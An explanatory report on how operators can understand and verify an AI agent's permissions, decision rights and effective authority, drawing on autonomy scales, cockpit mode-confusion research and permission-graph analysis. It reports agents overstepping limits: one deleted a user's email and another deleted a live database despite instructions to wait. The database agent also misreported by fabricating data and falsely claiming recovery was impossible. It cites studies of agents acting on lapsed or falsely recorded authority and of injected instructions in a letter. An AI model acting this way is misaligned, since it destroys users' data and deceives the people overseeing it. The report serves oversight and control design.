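# Making an AI agent's authority visible to its operators

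## What authority an AI agent can hold

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Most agents today are built around a large language model, which other software connects to mailboxes, databases, payment services or the files on a computer. A person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent with access to a bank account can make the payment itself. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent may access and which decisions it may make alone, and whoever supervises the agent needs to know these limits.

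In this invented example, a company's accounts department runs an invoice agent that handles 40 invoices a day. The agent reads the accounts mailbox and the supplier files, and edits the ledger. It can make payments of up to €2,000 each without approval, but must ask before making a larger one. It can also start a sub-agent, a second agent that works on its behalf, to look up suppliers. It reaches the company's systems with an access token, which is data that a program presents to prove it may act. The finance manager granted the token, and a clerk in the department supervises the agent during the day.

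### How an agent acts

The model inside the invoice agent cannot pay anyone itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, "the model never runs anything on its own". A developer gives the model a list of tools and the required format for each tool's inputs. To call a tool, the model produces a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of values. Other software reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result. The model then continues, sometimes for many rounds, until it produces a final answer. For a typical invoice, the model requests a payment of €1,450 to a supplier, the company's software checks the request, and the bank's payment service moves the money and sends back a confirmation. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the software that runs this loop around the model a "harness".

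The software's check on each request works whether or not the model cooperates. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software compares each request with the deny rules first, then with the rules that require a person's confirmation, then with the allow rules. The first matching rule applies, so an allow rule cannot override a deny rule. Written instructions influence what the model attempts, but they do not change what the software allows. If the finance manager writes "pay only suppliers on the approved list" into the agent's instructions, the model will probably comply, but payment software that enforces the list will refuse every other account even if the model does not comply.

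Where the check runs also matters. Most tools run on the developer's side, but Anthropic runs some, such as web search, on its own servers. Such a search has usually happened before the developer's software receives any notice of it, so a check only in that software would come too late.

### Permissions, decision rights and operators

A permission is a software-enforced right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a mailbox or writing to a ledger. A decision right is the rule on whether the agent may settle a matter alone, must ask first or may not act. An agent's authority consists of its permissions and its decision rights. Its effective authority is everything those permissions let it bring about, directly or through other programs, accounts and agents, and can be much wider. The invoice agent's access to the payment service is a permission, and the €2,000 threshold is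 a decision right. The threshold's existence does not establish whether the payment service would refuse an unapproved payment of €5,000.

Codex, another coding agent, has a separate setting for each of the two. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode, which sets where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. The settings can be combined freely. With approvals set to "never", Codex never stops to ask, whether it is in a read-only sandbox, where it can do little but read files, or has no sandbox and can edit files, run commands and use the network. A person who noticed only the lack of interruptions could not tell which of these arrangements was in use. Many products bundle such choices into a permission mode, a single setting that determines which actions run at once, which are reviewed and which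 need approval.

In this report, the operator is the person who supervises an agent at work and can approve, correct or stop it. For the invoice agent, that is the clerk. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* uses the word for companies and individuals that access the Claude models through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build products, and that often do not follow conversations as they happen. Under that definition, the invented company is the operator and the clerk is a user. The EU's AI Act uses the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors as operators, but not the clerk's role. When comparing a contract, a product manual and a legal text, it helps to check which meaning each one uses.

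### Ability, permission and the right to decide

What an agent is able to do, what its permissions let it do, and what it may decide alone are separate questions, though people who discuss agents often confuse them. Suppose a supplier writes to say that its bank details have changed. The agent has the ability to act on this because the model can read the letter and write a request to update the supplier file. It has permission if the file system accepts a change sent with the finance manager's token, which someone can check by looking at the system's settings or by trying. Whether the agent has the right to decide on the change without the clerk is settled only if somebody at the company has made a rule about it.

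The awkward case is an agent that has the ability and the permission but not the decision right. Then only a sentence in the agent's instructions keeps the letter from leading to changed bank details. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model that is instructed to act as a research analyst but may still be able to construct an order and request its execution. According to the paper, role instructions can steer behaviour but do not by themselves create an enforced boundary, and having a tool does not imply permission to use it.

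An agent can have permission to do something the person didn't ask for. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that users care whether an action matches what they wanted as well as whether the agent was free to take it. It therefore recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two. If the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay one bill and it also tidies up ten old ledger entries, every edit may fall within its permissions, but the edits are still overreach because they go beyond the task the agent was given.

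### What the model's reasoning leaves out

An agent's permissions are held in tokens, databases and payment services outside the model. The model's reasoning, the intermediate text it produces before an answer or an action, can reflect those permissions only if other software or a person has supplied the model with that information, which may be wrong or out of date. Many agents display some of this reasoning, and an operator might hope to learn the agent's authority from it because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see.

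*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent read, prepared and then wrote through ordinary tool calls, and the researchers changed the conditions on which its authority depended. When nothing signalled the change, all five models mostly completed an action they no longer had the authority to take. The agent could have discovered some of the changes with its own tools, but the models usually went ahead in those cases too. Among the models with a full set of answers, the counts ranged from 8 of 14 cases for GPT to 13 of 14 for Gemma. None of the agent's tools could reveal a change to the grant itself, so its reasoning, however complete, could not have included that change.

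An agent's own notes can also mislead it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested seven models at writing an agent's long-term memory and two at acting on it, using procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks. In the worst case, with one method of updating the memory, a model recorded false authority for 45.4% of unauthorised requests, with no attacker involved. When the memory contained a false entry, the acting models relied on it in 99.0% of trials. An operator who read such an agent's reasoning might find it orderly even though it started from an approval nobody gave.

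The agent's account also does not establish what it did. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding how an organisation may deploy an agent, separates that account from the authoritative record of execution. In its fictional bank, a "payment sent" entry in the agent's log does not count as a completed payment until a person or system has matched it with the payment system's own result. The clerk should likewise check the invoice agent's description of the limits on its authority against the token, the payment service and the company's written rules.

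### Five levels of autonomy

Permissions and decision rights soon add up to a long list, which is one reason people use a shorter description, the autonomy level. This is a grade on a scale of how much an agent does without human involvement. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. For agents, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role left to its user, the person or other agent that made the original request.

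| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on demand | Control the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts for long stretches and asks for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
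| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action | Approve or refuse, and name in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and acts alone | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. To show this, they keep the model, tools, computer, and request the same at every level. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At level 5, it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. The differences between the middle levels are subtler. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a bulleted format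 and asks the user to confirm it.

Adjacent levels can be closer in risk than their numbers imply, as Feng and colleagues point out themselves. If an agent can earn money alone at level 5, and a level 4 version can do so after one quick approval, the two pose similar risks. (They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would attest to an agent's maximum level.)

The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents an earlier scale, from Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI. An AI consultant, at level 2 of that scale, contributes only when a human calls on it. In the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, at level 3, and the agent does most of the work. An operator who hears that a system runs in "consultant mode" could therefore misunderstand who is in charge.

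### The allowed autonomy level

A scale based on the user's role doesn't tell an organisation how to choose a level. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil criticise the scale for offering no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what might follow if it went wrong. They propose two ratings. The capability level, C1 to C5, describes what the system can do and sets a ceiling on its autonomy. The allowed autonomy level, A1 to A5, describes what the organisation authorises it to do, and should go no higher than the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. Reviewers start from the ceiling and consider the possible harm, whether the actions are reversible and who would answer for them. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

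At A1 an agent performs a bounded task when a person calls on it, and at A2 it only advises. At A3 it begins to act under a person's supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At A4 people set goals and constraints but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 they set policies, and the agent operates within them. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

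The paper describes two deployed systems that the company holds one level below the ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can carry out several steps toward that goal unaided (C4), but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but the company limits it to advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These cases suggest that a large firm can use the two ratings in practice. They are weaker evidence that the ratings prevent harm, because the company's own staff wrote the paper and leave a broader evaluation to future work.

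### Why one level is not enough

The invoice agent reads freely and pays small sums without asking, but it must ask before paying large ones, so no single level on any of these scales fits it. The table below grades each of its actions by nearest fit on the user-role scale and on Cuneo and colleagues' five proposed "independence levels", numbered 0 to 4.

| Action | Decision right | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Independence level (Cuneo and colleagues) |
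|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox and supplier files | Acts alone | Observer | 0, assist |
| Edit the ledger | Acts alone | Observer | 3, bounded autonomous |
| Pay up to €2,000 | Acts alone | Observer | 3, bounded autonomous |
| Pay more than €2,000 | Must ask first | Approver | 2, act with approval |

Any single grade for the whole agent misleads somebody. If it is called a level 4 agent with the user as approver, the clerk may reasonably assume that every payment needs approval, when most do not. A grade based on the agent's least restricted action would leave out the one safeguard on large payments, and an average would not describe anything the agent does.

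An agent's independence level is also a poor measure of how much it can affect. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that runs in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can affect very little. If the finance manager raised the invoice agent's limit from €2,000 to €20,000, its independence level would still be 3, although each unapproved mistake could cost ten times as much.

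Cuneo and colleagues deal with this by using the level only as a summary of a separate, authoritative document, the operating envelope. The envelope lists the permitted and prohibited actions, the approvals required, and the accounts, tools and limits that apply. Where a workflow mixes actions, each keeps its own conditions. Their fictional bank assistant can look up accounts and prepare payments without asking, but the client has to approve every payment, so it is at level 2. If the bank later let the assistant invest money within a fixed mandate, that activity might qualify for level 3 after a separate decision, but the client would still have to approve bill payments.

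## How hidden authority weakens oversight

No one can watch everything an agent does, so operators decide what to check based on what they believe it may do without approval. If that belief is wrong, the agent's ordinary work may never reveal the mistake. Suppose the clerk believes that the invoice agent asks before making any payment above €500, when the limit is really €2,000. Every approval request the clerk receives is for a payment above €2,000, but each seems to confirm the clerk's belief. The agent makes payments between €500 and €2,000 without asking, and the clerk, seeing no requests, assumes there were no payments in that range.

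### How a false belief leads to a missed error

The clerk mistakenly expects the agent to ask before making a €900 payment, so they see no reason to look for one in the ledger, where it appears. Studying each request more closely wouldn't help much, because the clerk would still see only the payments that produce requests.

People can also be wrong about what enforces a limit. The clerk may assume that the payment service enforces a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions, and a product's settings can make this mistake more likely. While the agent follows the rule, an instruction and an enforced limit look the same to the clerk. Weeks of good behaviour make the clerk more confident, but they don't show that anything would stop the agent from breaking the rule.

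Correct beliefs about an agent's authority can become outdated. At the end of a busy month, the finance manager might raise the limit to €5,000 to clear a backlog and forget to tell the clerk, who would keep supervising by the old limit.

When something goes wrong, people who misunderstand the agent's authority may also have more trouble stopping the agent. The clerk might close the agent's window while the program keeps running on a server with the finance manager's token, or stop the right program only after the bank has received the payments. Afterwards, nobody may be able to establish who decided to make the payments. The clerk was waiting for the agent to ask for approval, the finance manager thought the clerk was checking, and the bank's record shows the finance manager's credentials for a payment that no person approved.

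### Mode errors in the cockpit

Researchers studied failures like these in aircraft decades before language-model agents existed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, started from the older idea of a mode error, in which a person does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. With a simple device such as a word processor, a mode error caused trouble only when the user did something. An airliner's Flight Management System can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. It also changes mode by itself, for instance when it reaches a set altitude, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode can go wrong by doing nothing.

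Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode an automated system is in or what that mode does. It often becomes apparent through an automation surprise, when the system does something the operator didn't expect. Engineers now have formal tests to check a design for potential mode confusion.

Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already set, so the selection also activated a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which put the engines at idle and disregarded the programmed altitude limits. There were two other ways to enter this mode. The pilot probably didn't expect this one to activate it, and so may not have watched for a mode change. The crew didn't discover what had happened until 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

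In an experiment that Sarter and Woods also report, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated mission containing planted problems. One was an aborted takeoff, in which a pilot needs full manual control of engine power. 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was still setting the power automatically, so they did not disconnect it. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was just following the standard procedure. In the debriefing, 15% of the pilots who had missed the autothrottle's role could describe the active settings, though they had not used that knowledge during the aborted takeoff.

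Some pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a human crew member, who would know to act on a new target. A person who types "ask me first" to an AI agent can make a similar mistake, because typing the instruction does not switch on anything that enforces it.

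Sarter and Woods attribute these problems to pilots' faulty understanding of how the modes work and to displays that show too little about what the automation is doing. A better display directly addresses only the second cause. They also suggest using fewer and simpler modes, which would leave pilots with less to track.

### What pilots looked at and what they noticed

A later study tracked the eyes of ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines as they flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the findings in 2007.

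The 747-400 shows its current modes as short labels on the main flight display. When a mode changes, a green box surrounds the new label for 10 seconds. NASA's review of eye-tracking research gives the following figures from the study's original project report.

| Type of mode change | Share that pilots did not look at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
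| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

Pilots therefore left about a third of their own selections unverified, even though they had just made them. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that pilots spent only 2.5% of their viewing time on the labels, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, against 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. They preferred to watch what the aircraft was doing, through readings such as speed and altitude. The share of time varies between studies. In another study that Sarter reviews, with ten crews, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the labels for about 12% of the flight.

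The result for missed changes has some independent support. Six crews each flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice. According to NASA's review, they did not look at 40% of 418 mode changes within 20 seconds. The crews were meant to look at each change and then call it out, but they made only 146 callouts for 521 changes, and only 32 of those callouts followed a look at the label.

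Even when pilots looked at a false label, they often did not react. Three times during each 747-400 flight, the experimenters replaced a label with one that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. NASA counts 31 cases in which a pilot looked at a false label, and only one in which a pilot called it out as an error. This was a hard test, because the false labels did not change how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who relied on speed and altitude would have seen a normal flight.

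Another planted event did affect the flight. After a pilot entered a revised cruising altitude, the system switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that they had the right mode. Nine others looked at the label but left the mode as it was. The remaining seven either did not look or had missing eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

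Mumaw and Billman point out that eye tracking can overstate or understate what pilots notice. A pilot may stare at a label while thinking about something else, or notice a change in peripheral vision without looking at it directly. The 40% figure is therefore not an exact count of the changes that pilots missed. The failure to descend is stronger evidence because it depended on what the pilots did rather than where they looked.

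### How far the comparison with agents goes

An agent's operator is in some ways like those pilots. Both supervise a system that works alone for long stretches and can change mode without a command from them. Sarter and Woods note that a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time, and that a system is harder to track when several people can change it without consulting one another. The clerk and the finance manager could easily run into both problems.

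But an aircraft's modes follow fixed rules, so a pilot who knows the mode, the rules and the situation can in principle work out what the system will do next. A language model may follow an instruction a hundred times and then fail to, so an operator can know an agent's mode and still be wrong about its next action. An agent can also lose an instruction while its permission mode stays the same, and a correct mode label would then show no change.

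The 747-400 pilots were trained and sat at the controls throughout the flight, with speed and altitude displayed in front of them. The clerk has other work to do, and a wrong payment can look just like a correct one. This suggests that agents' operators might miss more than pilots do. However, most payments can wait an hour, while an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air for a decision, so software can make an agent stop and ask in many situations where an autopilot has to carry on.

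The studies show that people can overlook a mode change that a display highlights, and can look at a label without understanding what it means, even when supervising the system is a central part of their job. The percentages from the simulators are not estimates for AI agents.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using to manage her email. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her much larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages.

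In a post that Fortune (2026) and other outlets quoted, Yue described watching the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to stop it there. The agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts, but the promise did not remove its permission to delete email.

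Yue evidently believed that the agent would wait for her approval, and she had some reason to, because the model had usually complied during the weeks with the test inbox. But she could not learn from those weeks whether anything else would prevent a deletion if the model did not comply.

The agent's access allowed it to delete messages, and no check enforced her request to wait for approval. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during "compaction", in which an agent's software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. If the summary left out her request, the model was then working without it, which would also explain why the trouble began with the larger inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring her commands, but this is misleading if the request was no longer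 in the text the model received.

Yue saw the deletions happening and tried to intervene, but the first control she tried did not work. She also could not tell from her inbox whether an instruction had survived compaction, so she could not see the change that probably caused the deletions.

### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. On the ninth day of the project, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware.

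Lemkin already knew that the agent did not reliably observe code freezes. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which he recalls being excited to return to Replit the day before, "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He kept using the agent where it could reach a live database, perhaps because he saw the earlier breaches as a nuisance and did not expect one to destroy data.

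The freeze and the instruction to show changes first were both orders to the agent, and neither prevented the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) similarly describes Lemkin's restriction as an instruction not to change code without permission. According to Geeks Around Globe, Replit's later fixes included separating databases, which can keep development work away from live data even if the agent doesn't follow instructions.

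Some of what Lemkin could see was false. According to SFist, he said the agent fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that could return a project to an earlier state and undo database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but he later tried the rollback and, as Vanlightly recounts, got the data back.

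It is also hard to say who decided to delete the database. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part" and told Lemkin that it had "panicked". These statements are generated text and do not establish what caused the deletion. They sound like a confession, which draws attention away from the decisions that people made. Lemkin had prohibited changes, but somebody had designed or configured the system so that the agent could still delete live data.

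### Would a better display have prevented the harm?

A better display could have helped Yue most before she connected her main inbox. If it had shown her that the agent could delete messages and that her written request was the only safeguard against this, she might have let it read messages but not delete them. The display would then have prevented the harm, but only by leading her to change a permission.

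Once the deletions had begun, a display would have helped much less. A notice that the agent had lost her instruction might have warned her earlier, if she had seen and understood it in time. But she did notice the deletions, and her first attempts to stop them still failed. A stop button that worked from her phone would probably have saved some of the messages. A check that held every deletion until she approved it could have saved all of them, even if she had never looked at the screen.

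The database case gives weaker support for displaying an agent's authority. Lemkin had already seen the agent break code freezes, so a "not enforced" label would have repeated much of what he knew. It might still have changed his mind by making clear that nothing blocked the agent, rather than that a working barrier sometimes failed. Information about recovery would have been more useful. If the rollback option had appeared next to the agent's claim that the data was gone, Lemkin could have checked the claim sooner. That would have shortened the crisis but not prevented the deletion.

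In both cases, a display alone would have been an unreliable safeguard. This is a judgement about what might have happened, based mainly on what two users posted. Both failures were also unusually visible, and software can block actions like deleting an inbox or a database, or hold them for approval. Many errors are harder to notice and fall within an agent's permissions. A payment limit won't stop an agent from paying a fake €900 invoice if the amount is within the limit, so somebody still has to know that the agent will pay such an invoice without asking.

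### Counting the payments nobody reviews

The clerk's mistaken belief about the €500 limit can be given a rough cost. All the figures here are illustrative. Of the invoice agent's 40 daily payments, suppose that 12 fall between €500 and €2,000. The agent makes them alone, but the clerk believes that it would have asked. Suppose also that 2% of these payments are wrong, perhaps because the agent has paid the same invoice twice. Over 20 working days:

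12 payments × 20 days × 0.02 = 4.8 wrong payments

On average, 4.8 wrong payments a month would go out without anyone reviewing them. Each is worth between €500 and €2,000, so they would total between €2,400 and €9,600 in an average month. If the errors are independent, there is less than a 1% chance of a month without any.

Now suppose the clerk learns the real limit and checks a random half of these payments, or six a day. On average, the clerk would review 2.4 of the wrong payments and leave the other 2.4 unreviewed.

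| Arrangement | Wrong payments reviewed | Wrong payments not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk believes the limit is €500 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Clerk knows the limit but checks none of the payments | 0 | 4.8 |
| Clerk knows the limit and checks half | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Company lowers the enforced limit to €500 | 4.8 | 0 |

Knowing the limit changes these numbers only if the clerk acts on it. Lowering the enforced limit sends all these payments to the clerk, but it also adds 12 approval requests a day, and people who face many requests may start approving them without much thought.

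The clerk also won't always catch an error in a payment they check. If they notice three out of four, they will catch 1.8 of the 4.8 errors and miss 3.0. A check before payment can keep the money in the account, but after payment the company has to try to recover it from the supplier. If the clerk has time for only six checks a day, they could choose the six largest payments in the range instead of a random half. If the error rate is the same across the range, they would review the same number of wrong payments on average, but more of the money at risk.

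## Working out what the agent can do

Correcting the clerk's belief about the €500 limit requires knowing the real limit, and often nobody at a company knows it in full. Before designing a display for the clerk, somebody should list the agent's permissions, work out what they allow in combination, and trace what other programs and people do with the agent's output.

### Listing what the agent holds

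The inventory starts with the agent's identity, the account under which it acts. Michael Scott, Immuta's security chief, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that he first wants to know whether an agent has a dedicated identity or relies on a user's permissions. An agent that borrows a person's account may be able to reach things the person never meant it to use. Scott also wants to know what the agent can access, why, and whether that access ends when the work is done.

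An inventory for the invoice agent might look like this. All the entries are illustrative.

| Item | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The finance manager's account | See whose name the payment service records |
| Credential | One access token | Read its settings at the service that issued it |
| Tools | Read mail, read and write files, edit the ledger, pay, request approval, start a sub-agent | Read the tool list that the model receives |
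| Resources | Accounts mailbox, ledger, supplier files, payment service | Try each operation on test records |
| Spending limit | €2,000 per payment without approval; no limit on the number or the total | Submit a test payment of €2,001 |
| Expiry date | None | Read the token's settings |

The payment service refuses the test payment, so it does enforce the €2,000 limit. The agent only needs to read the supplier files, but the test on those files shows that it can also edit them, including the bank details. It uses the finance manager's token, which gives anything that uses it the manager's permission to edit.

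The names of permissions are a poor guide to what they allow. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the password. It divides access into "scopes", each covering a set of operations. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that Google Calendar's scope for reading public events allows more operations than its scope for reading events, although its name sounds narrower. An inventory of an agent's permissions should therefore list the operations each one allows.

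The inventory should also record limits on the details of each operation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can see from the values it may pass to them, such as a recipient or an amount, and from the data that comes back. Software often controls only which tools the agent can see. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that agent frameworks commonly restrict the set of tools by default but do not authorise each call. For such a framework, the inventory should record that the framework controls whether the agent can make payments, but not the recipient or amount of each payment.

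Expiry dates should have their own line because checking every call does not replace them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes correct authorisation at each moment from least privilege over an agent's whole life. If the finance manager grants the agent access to an archive for one audit without an expiry date, the agent will still pass the permission check a year after the audit ends.

### When permissions narrow and when they add up

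For an agent to use a resource by any one route, the person it acts for must usually have the right, the agent's grant must include it, and the resource's own policy must accept the request. Suppose an agent acts for a finance manager who may pay up to €50,000, the agent's token covers payments up to €10,000, and the payment service accepts up to €2,000 without approval. The agent can then pay up to €2,000 without approval, the smallest of the three limits.

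Separate routes add up. If the company also gave the agent a purchasing card with a €1,000 limit, the agent could put €2,000 through the payment service and €1,000 on the card for the same bill. Writing U for what the user may do, A for what the agent's grant allows and R for what the resource accepts, an agent with two routes has these permissions:

(U₁ ∩ A₁ ∩ R₁) ∪ (U₂ ∩ A₂ ∩ R₂)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what all the sets share, and ∪ combines everything in any of them. If an auditor mixes them up, intersecting what separate accounts can do makes the agent look safer than it is, and taking the union of conditions that must all hold makes it look more dangerous than it is.

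A condition narrows the result only if some software checks it. A piece that the vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News describes a marketing company whose staff share one agent with broad access to customer data. A new employee, whose own account could not open the detailed records, asks the agent why customers are leaving and receives them. The database saw only the agent's account, so the employee's limits had dropped out of the calculation. (The vendor sells a product for this problem, and the example is best read as an illustration.)

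Overlapping grants also make access hard to remove. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined Google's published scope tables for 23,852 operations. For 10,859 of them, Google lists more than one scope, any one of which is enough. An agent that loses one scope may therefore still be able to perform the same operation through another.

### The confused deputy

Rights from different sources can also combine in ways nobody intended. The standard example is from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a slightly altered account of events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any Tymshare customer could run the compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output.

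The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records, even though the customer never had permission to access the file.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's rights, and could not indicate which it was using. The compiler could have refused that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and carry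 the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a reference to the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no reference to it to give.

The invoice agent is in the compiler's position when a letter arrives announcing new bank details. If the agent acts on the letter, it uses the finance manager's right on behalf of a stranger. It is also easier to confuse than the compiler, which received file names and commands through separate channels. Language-model agents mix instructions with data, as Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, so the invoice agent can mistake a sentence in the letter for an order from the clerk.

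### From permissions to effects

The customer at Tymshare had no permission to write to the billing file but could still destroy it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, from authority, which is the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. The paper's "authority" corresponds to an agent's effective authority and excludes decision rights.

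In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to send Bob messages and copies the file into them, Bob has authority to read it even though his permissions have not changed. Karp (2026) gives a simpler example in a mailing-list post. Someone with permission to call a service that updates a database has authority to make that update.

Two programs can need very different authority to do the same job. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The `cp` command receives two file names and must find and open the files itself, so it needs access to anything the user might name. The `cat` command can receive two files that are already open, and needs nothing else. Many agents work like `cp`. The company gives the invoice agent access to the whole supplier directory so that it can find one record, although other software could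 find the record and give the agent only that.

### Drawing the permission graph

To find an agent's effective authority, an auditor can draw the agent, the people, the programs and the resources as points, with an arrow wherever one can change what another contains or does. For the invoice agent, the main arrows are these:

```
agent --edits--> supplier file --gives account number--> payment service
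agent --pays up to €2,000------------------------------> payment service
agent --asks--> clerk --approves larger payments-------> payment service
agent --edits--> ledger --informs--> clerk
payment service --sends money--> bank accounts
```

The auditor first lists the operations the agent can perform directly, then adds every effect that another program or person could produce from something the agent wrote, sent or started. The auditor repeats the second step with the enlarged list until a round adds nothing new.

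In the first round, the agent can edit the ledger and the supplier file, pay up to €2,000 and ask the clerk to approve larger payments. The second round adds control over where money goes, because the payment service takes account numbers from the supplier file. It also adds influence over the clerk, who consults the ledger before approving anything. In the third round, the clerk approves an €8,000 payment to a familiar supplier, and the money goes to an account number that the agent entered.

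The inventory listed a spending limit of €2,000, but the graph shows that the agent can help send any amount the clerk will approve to any account. The clerk's approval does not prevent this if the request shows only the supplier's name and the amount.

If the graph is complete and no path leads from the agent to the payroll system, the agent cannot affect payroll. If a path exists, the agent might be able to. Miller and Shapiro describe these answers as a reliable "no" and a "maybe", and explain that analyzing permissions alone in effect treats every program as hostile. An auditor can narrow a "maybe" by considering how a program on the path behaves. For example, if the payment service always rejects an account number that changed within the past week, the path through the supplier file is slower and easier to interrupt. A clerk's habit of telephoning suppliers is a weaker reason to remove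 an arrow, because the clerk could skip the call on a busy day.

Larger organisations may have hundreds of agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes drawing an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write to a resource that the second reads, or when the two can communicate. Communication counts in both directions because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its replies. Parisel also warns about agents that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A review of what each agent can open would miss them.

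To keep the graph manageable, Parisel retains only the arrows whose weight reaches a threshold that the organisation chooses. The weight depends on how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation's hierarchy. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains two resources, the distance between them is

F × 2^−(2D+1)

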